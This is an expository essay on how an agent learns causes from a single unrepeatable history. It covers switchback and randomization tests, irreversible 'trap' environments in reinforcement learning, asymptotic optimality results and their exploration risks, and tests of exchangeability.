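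They also simulated what happens when the experimenter assumes the wrong m. The current action and the two before it each added 1 to the outcome, so the true m was 2 and the true effect was 3. Over many simulated experiments of 120 periods, the estimates with the right m averaged 3.02 and had a variance of about 8. Assuming m = 3 left the average almost unchanged but raised the variance to about 12. Assuming m = 1 gave an average of 2.02. More data can make up for the precision lost by guessing too high, but it can't remove the error caused by guessing too low. This is a reason to guess high, though not close to the length of the experiment, where the variance is usually too large for the estimate to be useful.

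A strict cut-off may be unrealistic if the effects of an action fade gradually. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies effects that shrink by a constant factor each period. If the experimenter uses every observation, blocks of length L leave a bias of about 1/L and a random error of about √(L/T) over T periods, ignoring constants. These balance when L is about T^(1/3), so the error can't shrink faster than 1/T^(1/3). If the experimenter throws out a suitable burn-in period after each switch, the error shrinks like √(log T / T). Starting from 1,000 periods, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 175 times as many periods with burn-in and 1,000 times as many without it. But the experimenter still needs some idea of how quickly the effects fade to choose the length of the burn-in. Neither method applies to an action that the experimenter can never undo.

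Bojinov and colleagues offer a way to test a proposed m. The experimenter runs one experiment designed for a short carryover and another designed for a longer one, then checks whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In their simulations, where the true carryover was two periods, the test of "at most one period" gave a p-value of 0.35 with 120 periods, 0.16 with 1,020, and 0.037 with 2,010. A small p-value counts against the hypothesis, and each of these comes from a single simulated run. For the coffee drinker, 2,010 periods is five and a half years of nights, and the test needs two experiments of that length.

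The test also needs either two comparable units or two stretches of one unit's history far enough apart that the first doesn't affect the second. An agent with one history has only the second option, and it must already have a bound on the carryover to know how far apart is far enough. Agreement between the estimates doesn't establish the bound either. In the example with a delay of 30 days, designs for carryovers of one day and two days would both give estimates that average 2. In practice the bound has to come from what the experimenter knows about the subject. In the ride-hailing case, Bojinov and colleagues report that the effects of a temporary price rise typically disappear after an hour or two, which is a local fact of the kind Norton describes.

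### A test that needs no bound

Even without any bound on carryover, an experimenter can test whether the action made any difference at all. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, developed the method partly for a London hedge fund that had spent a year randomly assigning its trading orders to human traders or computer algorithms.

Suppose the coffee drinker tosses a coin on each of ten afternoons to decide whether to drink coffee. She has a bad night after every coffee and a good night after every day without it. To test whether coffee matters, she supposes that no coffee affects any night, whether the same night or a later one. Her ten nights would then have been the same however the coin landed. Only the coin was random, and the chance that coffee would fall on exactly the bad nights is 1/1,024. If she counts the opposite pattern as equally striking,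 the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

Multiplying ten halves together was unjustified when nobody had said how the tosses depended on one another. Here she tossed the coin herself, and she has good reason to think that the tosses are independent of one another and of the street noise. The nights can depend on each other in any way. Even if ten bad nights during the roadworks amount to a single event, the calculation still holds, because the tosses would have had to match the nights one at a time.

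The general method is to hold the outcomes fixed, redraw the sequence of actions many times by the same random procedure, and count how often the redrawn sequences give an estimate at least as extreme as the original estimate. The probability of each action may depend on what has happened so far, but it must be known, must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and must not depend on how future outcomes would turn out. Bojinov and Shephard don't need to assume stationarity or a limit on carryover.

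If she rejects the hypothesis of no effect, she still doesn't know how large the effect is or whether a daily habit would be good or bad, so she has little basis for deciding what to do next. After T days there are 2(2ᵀ − 1) potential outcomes, one for each day and each sequence of choices up to that day. Over ten days that makes 2,046, of which she sees ten. Bojinov and Shephard can estimate some average effects without further assumptions by measuring them along the sequence of actions the agent actually took. For example, they can estimate the average effect of a day's action on that day's outcome, given the actions that came before it.

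They acknowledge that the quantity they estimate then depends on that path. If coffee disturbs her sleep only when she had none the day before, she will correctly find that another cup has almost no effect if she drinks it nearly every day, and a large one if she rarely does. Neither result describes how coffee affects her sleep in general. They suggest reducing this dependence by averaging over more of the recent choices, but this makes the estimates less precise.

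### What the coin balances

An unrecorded cause, such as noise from next door, can't influence a fair coin. Over many repetitions of the experiment, noisy nights would therefore fall equally often on coffee days and other days, even if she never thought of noise. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, an article on clinical trial design, points out that people often mistake this for balance in each individual trial. If ten nights are noisy, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least eight fall on the same kind of day. With 1,000 noisy nights, each kind of day will almost certainly get between 45 and 55 per cent of them.

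The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this one of their main complaints about the prestige of randomized trials in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), which argues that the public, and sometimes researchers, trust trials too much compared with other methods. Randomization doesn't make the groups equal in everything except the treatment or guarantee a precise estimate, and researchers still have to think about other causes. Basu (2018) nevertheless calls the need for such trials in economics "beyond dispute" in *The trials of randomized control*, a commentary on their article.

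The randomization test's p-value already allows for chance imbalance, because the redrawn sequences include unbalanced ones. Imbalance does more damage to the estimate, as the four-day experiment shows. An agent who knows which days are noisy can reduce the problem by tossing separately for noisy and quiet days, but the coin was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

*Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2015) shows that a Bayesian who trusts a single prior never strictly gains by assigning treatments at random, because some assignment is the most informative under that prior and the agent can choose it directly. Randomizing helps when there are enough subjects and the experimenter has to satisfy an audience whose priors differ, since any deliberate choice of subjects could look rigged to someone. The audience can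 also stand for the experimenter's own doubts about the prior. Deaton and Cartwright likewise say that trials need few assumptions and that this is an advantage "when persuading distrustful audiences".

The theorem in favour of randomizing assumes that outcomes are i.i.d. among subjects with the same recorded characteristics. An agent experimenting on its own history doesn't have such subjects. It can still use the randomization test, but it can't apply the theorem unchanged.

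### Later and elsewhere

Suppose that the coffee drinker runs a perfect experiment from January to June, finds that daily coffee shortened her sleep by 5 minutes a night, and wants to use the result in July. Her coin tosses balanced the unknown causes at work between January and June, but they provide no information about causes that first appear in July. Slow ageing could also change coffee's effect on her without her noticing.

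Deaton and Cartwright make the same point about other groups of people. In the working-paper version of their article, they say that a trial's estimates apply only to the trial sample, and that extending them to anyone else requires a justification. They think that demanding "external validity", meaning results that hold outside the trial, expects too much of a trial and undervalues what it can contribute. They say researchers should combine trials with theory and other evidence to find out why something works.

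Banerjee and colleagues use an example from earlier work to show why the reason matters. A new technology raises a person's chance of success by R, but only if the person makes the effort to use it, and people make the effort only if they expect it to be worthwhile. A randomized trial then measures R multiplied by the share of people who expected this. If R is 0.4 and the share is half, the trial measures an effect of 0.2. In a town where the share is a tenth, the effect is 0.04. Publishing the result may also change what people expect in the town where the trial was run, which would make a correct measurement out of date.

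Someone who knows R and people's expectations can predict the effect in each place, but the 0.2 alone isn't enough. Banerjee and colleagues describe a trial that recovers R by asking people how much they would pay for the technology and then randomizing among those who offer the same amount. The calculation depends on a model of why people make an effort, which the randomization doesn't provide.

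They also prove a result about using an experiment in one environment to advise on another. They assume that, for at least some of a sceptical audience, nothing learned in the first environment restricts what to believe about the second. The best advice then depends only on the experimenter's own beliefs after seeing the data. They call the assumption "somewhat extreme" and propose that researchers add a section to their papers stating their guesses about other settings, so that others can check them later.

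For an agent with one history, the other environment is usually the future. The assumption is then less extreme, because nothing we have assumed about a general environment ties July to June. The agent may well have good reasons to expect July to resemble June, but they have to come from its prior or its knowledge of how the effect arises, not from the randomization in its experiment.

### Learning without intervening

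Often an agent can't randomize its actions, or can only observe. John Stuart Mill, whom Holland quotes, wrote in 1843 that without experiment or help from deduction, observation "can ascertain sequences and co-existences, but cannot prove causation".

Suppose stress affects the coffee drinker's sleep but coffee does not. Half her days are stressful, and she has a bad night after 60 per cent of those and after 20 per cent of calm days. She drinks coffee on 80 per cent of stressful days and 20 per cent of calm ones. She then has a bad night after 52 per cent of coffee days and 28 per cent of other days, a gap of 24 percentage points that coffee did not cause. Holland calls this gap the *prima facie* causal effect. It equals the real average effect only if the treated and untreated cases would have had the same outcomes on average without the treatment, or if some other difference happens to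 cancel out.

The gap is still useful for prediction. As long as she goes on choosing coffee in the same way and her stress stays as common, 52 per cent is the right forecast after a cup. If she started tossing a coin instead, that forecast would be wrong, because she would have a bad night after 40 per cent of coffee days and 40 per cent of the others. An agent that only wants to predict can learn a lot by watching, but one considering a new way of choosing has to work out what would happen if it used it.

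She could find the mistake if her diary also recorded stress. With or without coffee, 60 per cent of stressful days and 20 per cent of calm days end in a bad night. The comparison is sound if, among days with the same recorded stress, her choice of coffee is unrelated to how well she would have slept either way. She must also have made both choices on both kinds of day. If she always drank coffee under stress and never otherwise, the diary couldn't separate their effects.

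The philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose theory Holland discusses, defined causation using comparisons like this. An earlier event is a prima facie cause of a later one if it raises the later one's probability. A prima facie cause is spurious if some still earlier event accounts for the association, as stress does here, and genuine if no such event exists. But she can check only the earlier events she thought to record, and tossing a coin protects her against the ones she didn't think of.

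Economists who study monetary policy also can't rely on a coin toss, because central banks don't set policy at random. Bojinov and Shephard discuss a method by Joshua Angrist and Guido Kuersteiner for testing the delayed effects of monetary shocks from historical records. It assumes that the random disturbances to policy are independent of those to the economy, and that both are independent over time. The disturbances to policy take the place of the coin toss. An experimenter can make a coin toss independent of everything else, but an economist has to argue that the disturbances were independent.

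## Choices that cannot be undone: when a trial cannot be repeated

The coffee experiments assume that the drinker can give up coffee and go back to it later. Some choices can't be undone. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and its first choice fixes its reward for every day afterwards. In one environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 a day and the right door gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't observe any difference between the two environments before it chooses.

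A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent a probability for each action after each history. Only the first choice matters here, so we can describe a policy by the probability p that the agent goes left. Its expected daily reward is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so tossing a fair coin gives an expected reward of 1/2 in both environments, and any other value of p gives less than 1/2 in one of them.

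The agent learns from its first reward which environment it is in, but by then it has no choices left. If it could choose a door every day, it would lose only one day's reward by choosing wrongly at first, however long it lived. If it can choose only once and does so by tossing a coin, its expected reward over 1,000 days is 500 less than that of an agent that knows the good door. This shortfall against the best strategy is its *regret*.

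An agent can use a prior to choose a door, but the prior doesn't improve the guarantee. An agent that gives the first environment a probability of 0.9 will go left and expect 0.9 a day, but it will get nothing if it is wrong. Regret also depends on which uncertainties count as part of the environment. Suppose a fair coin inside a single environment determines which door is good. The best policy can then expect only 1/2 a day, so no policy has any regret, even though the prospects are the same as before for an agent that thought either door equally likely to be good.

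### The cost of exploring

A bad door is a *trap*, a state in which the agent does badly and which it cannot leave. Suppose an agent has 100 actions that it has never tried, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being a trap, independently of the others. If it sets out to try them all, it has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of avoiding every trap. This result depends heavily on independence, as it did with the coin tosses. If exactly one of the 100 actions is a trap, each can still have a 1 per cent chance of being it, but an agent that tries them all is certain to be trapped. If the actions are either all traps or all safe, with the same 1 per cent chance for each, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a trap.

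Exploring may still be worthwhile. Suppose the agent knows one safe action that yields a reward of 0.5 a day. One of 100 untried actions would yield 1 a day, and each of the other 99 has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a trap, after which the agent gets nothing. An agent that tries them in random order finds the good action before a trap with probability 0.63, so over a long life it does better on average by exploring. If the chance of a trap is 2 per cent, that probability falls to 0.43 and the agent should keep taking the safe action.

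The agent can't easily find out which of the two percentages is right. It can't estimate the risk by counting traps over many trials, because the first trap ends the trials. The probability of fifty safe trials is 0.61 if the risk is 1 per cent and 0.36 if it is 2 per cent, so fifty safe trials favour the lower risk by only about five to three.

### Resets and connected environments

Most proofs that an agent can learn to act well assume that it can't get permanently trapped. The simplest such assumption is a *reset*, which returns the agent to its starting position to begin another *episode*. A chess program gets a reset whenever it starts a new game, and Kolmogorov's die-thrower does something similar by putting the die back in the cup. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) explicitly assumes a reset action, so the environment doesn't need a path between every pair of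 states. An agent with a reset could open the left door in one episode and, if that was wrong, the right door in all later ones.

When an agent can't reset its environment, theorists often assume that it can get from any state to any other. This is the usual meaning of *ergodic* in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) object that such an environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. They compare this with assuming that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms built on that assumption often fail only slightly on real noise, but an algorithm that relies on always being able to recover may fail catastrophically when it can't.

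An agent that sees only part of its environment may not know which state it is in, so it can't deliberately go back to the start. In some environments it can still approximately reset. Suppose it is in one of two rooms that look alike, and wandering moves it to the other room with probability 0.4 at each step. After five steps it is in each room with a probability between 0.4998 and 0.5002, wherever it began, so it can start a new trial under almost the same conditions as the last. Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour published algorithms in 2005 for partly observed environments with a finite number of connected states. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, describe these algorithms as optimal for every such environment, apparently the largest class considered by then.

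### Recovering without going back

Ryabko and Hutter wanted a condition that does not refer to states. An agent doesn't need to return to an earlier state, as long as it can again get as much reward as before. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward per step remains possible after any finite sequence of actions. The environment with the two doors is not recoverable. (Strictly, the average may keep fluctuating, and the condition concerns the highest level it keeps returning to.)

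Their stronger condition, *value-stability*, also requires recovery to be fast. Suppose one person has acted badly for k steps and then learns the truth about the environment, while another has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first can match the second's reward from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. If the loss were √k, for example, someone who had made mistakes for 10,000 days would lose 100 days' reward. The chance of exceeding this loss must also shrink quickly enough as time passes, at a rate that doesn't depend on the history.

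Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments (one whose members can be put in a list), a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. The policy acts as if the first environment in the list that still fits the evidence were the true one. From time to time, it tests an environment with a higher attainable average by acting as if that one were true. These tests eventually eliminate the false candidates that matter, and because the policy recovers quickly from each test, the reward lost to testing is a shrinking share of the total.

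They also use an example without traps to show why slow recovery is a problem. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1. Action *b* gives 0, except that in some environments it gives 2 once the agent has taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. In each of these environments, the bonus is available only after some minimum number of *a*'s, which the agent doesn't know. After 1,000 days of *a*, testing for the bonus takes 1,001 days of *b*. If there is no bonus, an agent that keeps testing will have averaged less than 1/2 per day at the end of every test, when it could have averaged 1 by always taking *a*. If it stops testing, it will miss the bonus in any environment where the minimum is higher than the number of *a*'s it had taken before its last test.

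For environments that are recoverable but not value-stable, they prove a weaker result, that one policy can come close to the best average reward again and again but may do much worse in between. For environments with traps, they guarantee only the average reward that an agent can still get after the worst possible beginning, which is 0 in the two-door example.

### Optimal from here on

Other theorists allow traps but change the standard the agent must meet. Let V be a policy's expected total reward from today on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, about 90 per cent of the weight falls on the next 22 days. The agent's *shortfall* is V for the best policy minus V for its own, both calculated from its present history. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if its shortfall approaches zero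 in each of them. This standard has several versions.

| Standard | What must approach zero | An agent that chose the wrong door |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall, with probability 1 | Meets it |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected shortfall | Meets it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall over all days so far, with probability 1 | Meets it |
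| Sublinear regret | The reward lost since the first day, divided by the number of days | Fails it |

The agent behind the wrong door meets the first three standards because the best policy from there also gets 0. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), who defined the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, noted that an agent that walked into a "hell" it can't escape counts as optimal. They thought this was unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

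Even so, the strong version is hard to meet. They proved that, under any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But a second environment gives the same rewards until the agent makes a long enough run of "down" after that time, and then gives a reward of 1 for ever. Because the agent never makes that run, it sees the same rewards in both environments and never discovers the higher one.

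The weak version allows occasional long explorations. Lattimore and Hutter's agent mostly acts on the first environment in a list that fits its history. At each step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. It spends about a hundred of its first million steps exploring, but it never stops exploring and the bursts keep getting longer. They proved that this agent is weakly optimal if the discount factor is constant, but no computer could run it, because finding the first environment that fits isn't computable.

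The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it discounts rewards by 1/(t(t + 1)), then at age t half the weight on future rewards falls on the next t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. It would have to explore for stretches as long as its life so far. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is even weakly optimal under this discounting.

Agents that randomize do better. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for as far ahead as it plans, and then draws again. They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, even when the environments involve chance. *Nonparametric General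 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains intuitively why this works. If the agent draws an environment whose best policy also suits the true one, it does well, and its rewards are evidence against environments in which it would have earned less. If it draws an environment in which it would have earned more than it actually does, the low rewards are evidence against that environment.

This agent isn't strongly optimal, because in some environments it never stops making detours that reduce its reward. Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomizing agent could be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that one could, for agents that look only a bounded distance ahead, by presenting an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

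To get sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues had to exclude traps again. They compare an agent that has acted as badly as possible until day t with one that has acted optimally, and require the gap between the best values the two can still obtain to shrink to zero as t grows. With two doors the gap stays at 1, so this condition fails. They recommend taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because it gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It may even require the agent to explore them, since any could contain hidden treasure.

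### Why an optimal agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. Suppose an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, and its actual environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would bring about the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

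The first step of the proof shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some plan only seven times. Another computable environment matches the real one except that an eighth attempt brings maximal rewards for ever. The agent would have the same history there, so it would never make the eighth attempt and its behaviour would never become optimal. The second step uses the same arithmetic as the hundred untried actions. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding it through n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

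If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call losing that ability incapacitation, because almost any useful ability includes some means of self-destruction. They note that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities to cause the event may continue but become rarer and rarer.

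The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and if ε is tiny the agent may survive for a very long time. An agent that never explored would also be destroyed eventually if it faced some constant risk that it couldn't control. The theorem adds that guaranteeing optimality forces the agent to create such risks itself. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to jump to find out.

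Their alternative, an agent called *Mentee*, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run its rewards at least match the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Kosoy had earlier proved a stronger guarantee for a simpler setting, with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully. Her agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, and its total regret stays finite as long as the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

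A mentor helps with the two doors if it knows which one is good. But Mentee's guarantee is only as good as its mentor, and the mentor must have learned about the traps somehow. This leads to a regress like the one Kelly raises for Norton's local facts. The mentor's regress stops if somebody could learn about the traps without falling into them.

### Learning about a trap before reaching it

People can sometimes learn that an irreversible choice would be disastrous without making it. For example, we know that an all-out nuclear war would be a disaster, though no one has fought one. Theorists of agency disagree about whether such warnings are reliably available in our world.

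On the optimistic view, the world has layers, and what an agent learns in one layer makes the next one safe to explore. Suppose a weak learner, such as evolution, falls into traps at a rate of one in 100,000 years. If it runs for 1,000 years, its total risk is about 1 per cent. A stronger learner then takes over, and what the first one learned keeps the second one's risk low, and so on. In billions of years, evolution has not produced a gene that destroyed all life. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions did not cause a catastrophe, although they knew too little physics to rule one out.

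Sceptics find this record less reassuring. Most species have died out, and the survival of other life would be little comfort if humans were gone. A species that had fallen into a fatal trap would also not be here to review the record. People avoid some dangers by thinking rather than by trial and error. They worked out how to deal with CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, through science and policy that no one person could have discovered in a lifetime. This example has limits, since governments acted only after some damage was apparent, and CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy humanity.

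The sceptics also object to agents that draw a hypothesis at random and act on it. Such an agent might give a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would hold back even worse weapons. It would then have a 5 per cent chance of starting such a war at each draw. The layered view can avoid this only if safer experience reduces the 5 per cent to almost nothing before the agent gets access to nuclear weapons.

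Several facts about our world make warnings more likely. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and the effects of most local actions fade. Small systems often behave like large ones, so an agent can try a policy in a city before a whole country. Together, these facts make many actions nearly reversible, at least for agents without too much power.

None of this helps with the two doors, because the agent can't learn which one is good by studying anything else. A theorist who wants a guarantee must assume that at least one of the two environments is impossible. Otherwise, the agent must act on the best available prior without a guarantee, at the risk that a badly chosen prior will keep it from harmless actions too. Assuming that warnings always come in time is close to assuming that the agent can learn what it needs, which is what needed explaining. The optimists' record comes from agents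 much weaker than those that could now do irreversible damage, so it is weakest as evidence about new powers.

### A single unbroken life

Researchers on *continual learning* study agents that never stop learning and never start again. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual theory doesn't suit such agents, because nobody can reset the real world or return to a state they have left. When resets are possible, a researcher can run a fixed policy for many episodes and get i.i.d. samples of the total reward it earns. An agent with a single life has no such samples, so it can't estimate its expected total reward, which is how theorists normally judge an agent.

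Bowling and Elelimy propose judging agents by *hindsight rationality*. For each day, they compare the reward the agent can expect over the next H days with the reward it could expect if it changed its policy in some systematic way from that day on, such as by always using one fixed policy. The agent's regret for not making the change is the average expected gain from making it, taken over all days so far. The agent is hindsight rational if this regret approaches zero or falls below it for every change in a given set. They do not assume that the environment is stationary or free of traps.

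An agent can estimate this regret from one history if it randomizes enough. It weights the observed outcomes by the probability of its actions under the changed policy, divided by their probability under the policy it followed. Bojinov and colleagues similarly divide outcomes by the probability of a sequence of treatments.

Under this standard, an agent's average regret approaches zero whichever of the two doors it chooses. Suppose H is 30 and the agent chooses the wrong door on the first day. The other door would have given it 30 more in reward that day. From the second day on, no change of policy would help, so after 1,000 days its average regret is 30/1,000, or 0.03, and still falling. Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure can't rank two agents with different histories. *Policy regret* does distinguish them, because it compares each agent's life with the one it would have had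 under another policy from the beginning, but an agent with only one life generally can't observe what would have happened under the other policy.

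## A coin whose runs double in length: data that are not i.i.d.

An agent that only observes and forecasts can't fall into a trap, but a long record can still mislead it. Suppose a coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, uses this sequence to show how a seemingly sensible Bayesian forecaster can keep making the same mistake forever.

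Each run is one toss longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it moves the share of heads back across one half. The first 31 tosses include 21 heads, just over two thirds. The next 32 are all tails, which leaves 21 heads in 63 tosses, exactly one third. The share keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds without approaching a limit, so the probability of heads is undefined on the frequency reading.

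A forecaster who doesn't know the pattern might use *Laplace's rule*. After n tosses with h heads, the rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss.

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Laplace's probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |
| 127 | 85 | 0.67 | 128 tails |

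At the end of every run of heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, and the next toss is tails. Someone who bets on the side that the rule favours loses 341 of the first 1,023 tosses, not counting ten on which the rule is undecided. Always betting on tails loses just as often. The losses come in blocks because about a third of each run passes before the rule favours the side that is coming up, and by then about half of all the bets so far have lost. Someone who bets that each toss will repeat the last one loses only at the nine changes between runs.

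### When the order seems not to matter

Laplace's rule follows from assuming that the tosses are independent with an unknown bias p, and that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A coin with bias p gives any particular sequence of n tosses with h heads a probability of pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The average of this over all biases is h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. The probability that the next toss is a head is the average for the sequence with one more head added, divided by the average for the sequence so far, which gives (h + 1)/(n + 2).

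An agent can arrive at forecasts of this kind without believing in anything as definite as a bias. De Finetti asked what follows if an agent merely finds the tosses exchangeable, or equally probable in every order. He proved that if the sequence is endless, there must be a distribution μ over biases such that

P(x₁…xₙ) = ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p)

for every n and every sequence of n tosses with h heads. The agent must therefore reason as if the tosses were i.i.d. with an unknown bias, and as if μ were its prior for that bias. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, describe the exchangeable distributions as exactly the mixtures of i.i.d. ones. Laplace's rule is the case in which μ is uniform. If all the tosses repeat the first, as in one of the earlier examples with ten tosses, they are exchangeable too, and μ puts half its weight on a bias of 0 and half on a bias of 1.

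The theorem holds only for infinite sequences. Suppose someone shuffles two cards, one marked "heads" and the other "tails". The two orders are equally probable, but no mixture of coins gives these probabilities, because every coin has some chance of landing the same way twice.

De Finetti's theorem lets an agent that can't repeat a trial replace a claim about the world with a judgement about what is relevant. The coffee drinker only has to think that shuffling the pages of her diary would lose no information about future nights, and doesn't have to show that all her nights happen under identical conditions.

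That judgement can be wrong, as it is for the coin with doubling runs. An agent that judges the tosses exchangeable makes the same forecast after 21 heads and 10 tails, whichever of the 44 million possible orders they came in, so it can never learn that outcomes come in runs. It also gives probability 1 to the share of heads converging, because the share converges for every coin in the mixture. The axioms allow the agent to be certain of this in advance, even though the share doesn't converge for this coin.

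### Certain and wrong

Theorists call a learning problem *realizable* if the agent's prior gives the true environment a positive probability, however small. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, in that case, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities along the history it actually sees. A prior that gives the true environment probability zero is *misspecified*, and this guarantee no longer holds.

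A misspecified prior sometimes does little harm. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast from Laplace's rule converges to 1/2, which is at least the best forecast that a fixed bias can give, but if the runs double in length, the forecast never converges.

Having i.i.d. data doesn't remove the problem either. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a statistician's blog post, describes an agent whose data are independent draws from an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1. The agent believes that all the data come from just one of these curves and starts by giving each a probability of 1/2, so its forecast for the first observation is exactly right. After that, the odds it gives for +1 over −1 are e^(2z), where z is the sum of the observations so far. This sum is a random walk. After 100 observations it is typically about 14 away from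 zero, so the agent gives odds of more than a trillion to one for one of the curves. It may later become just as sure of the other. The true average is 0, but the average the agent expects is hardly ever close to that.

The post adds that real Bayesian statisticians would not make this mistake, because they would simulate data from the fitted model, see that it looked nothing like the real data, and change the model. But this check is "completely outside the formal apparatus of Bayesian inference", so an agent that only updates its prior will never carry it out.

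An agent can also protect itself by starting with a wider prior. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to Laplace's assumptions and 0.01 to a rival hypothesis, which says that each toss differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability, all values being equally likely at the start. In the first 31 tosses, the outcome changes four times out of a possible 30, which is about 835 times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under Laplace's. The agent's probability for the rival therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.89, and it then forecasts well for most of each run.

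The rival also assumes exchangeability, but of the sequence of changes and repeats. This is wrong too, because the changes keep getting rarer, but the mistake does little harm. In both cases the agent has to choose a description of its record in which order doesn't matter, much as the coffee drinker had to choose which nights to count together.

### Testing as the data arrive

An agent that hasn't thought of a good rival hypothesis might still find out that its tosses aren't exchangeable. If it tests again after every toss, it has many chances to raise a false alarm, so a useful test has to limit the probability of ever raising one. For example, the agent can imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that the tosses are exchangeable. If every bet is fair under that hypothesis, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches £20 is at most 1/20. Reaching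 £20 is therefore good evidence that the hypothesis is false.

This doesn't work directly for exchangeability. The hypothesis includes coins of every bias, so a bet must not be profitable on average against any of them. But a bet that gains if the next toss is heads is profitable against a coin that nearly always lands heads, and the same goes for tails, so the gambler can never make a bet that might gain. Ramdas and colleagues prove this and then find a way around it.

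Their statistic, R, is a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of the tosses so far, averaged over hypotheses in which the chance of heads depends only on the previous toss. The denominator is the probability of the same tosses under the coin that fits them best in hindsight. If the tosses come from one coin, the best-fitting coin makes them at least as probable as the true coin does. R is therefore never larger than the capital of a gambler who bets at odds that are fair for the true coin, so the probability that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The same limit holds for all exchangeable tosses, because their distributions are mixtures of the distributions for single coins.

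On the doubling sequence, R first passes 20 at toss 27. It is about 62 after 31 tosses and about 170 million after 63. Ramdas and colleagues prove that R grows exponentially if the frequencies of heads and of each pair of successive outcomes converge, and the frequency of heads after heads differs from its frequency after tails. The frequencies don't converge in the doubling sequence, but R still grows exponentially because so few tosses differ from the one before.

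Another family of tests gets around the same obstacle by hiding some of the data from the gambler. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews these tests, which use *conformal martingales*, and reports that all the methods then known for testing whether data are i.i.d. as they arrive were of this kind. Suppose the coffee drinker ranks each night's wait for sleep among all the nights so far. If the nights are i.i.d., the latest one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, whatever places the earlier nights took when they were new. A gambler who sees only these places can bet on them at fair odds, and will make money if the latest night keeps coming near the top. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) states the general version, in which each new observation gets a p-value and, if the data are i.i.d., these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

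All of these tests miss some departures from exchangeability. If a coin lands heads twice, tails twice, heads twice and so on, heads follows heads as often as it follows tails, so R goes to zero. Ramdas and colleagues show how to extend the test to patterns that depend on more than the previous toss, and how to combine infinitely many such tests into one. There are also departures that no test can detect. If only the first toss has a different bias, for example, the tosses aren't exchangeable, but one toss is too little evidence to show it.

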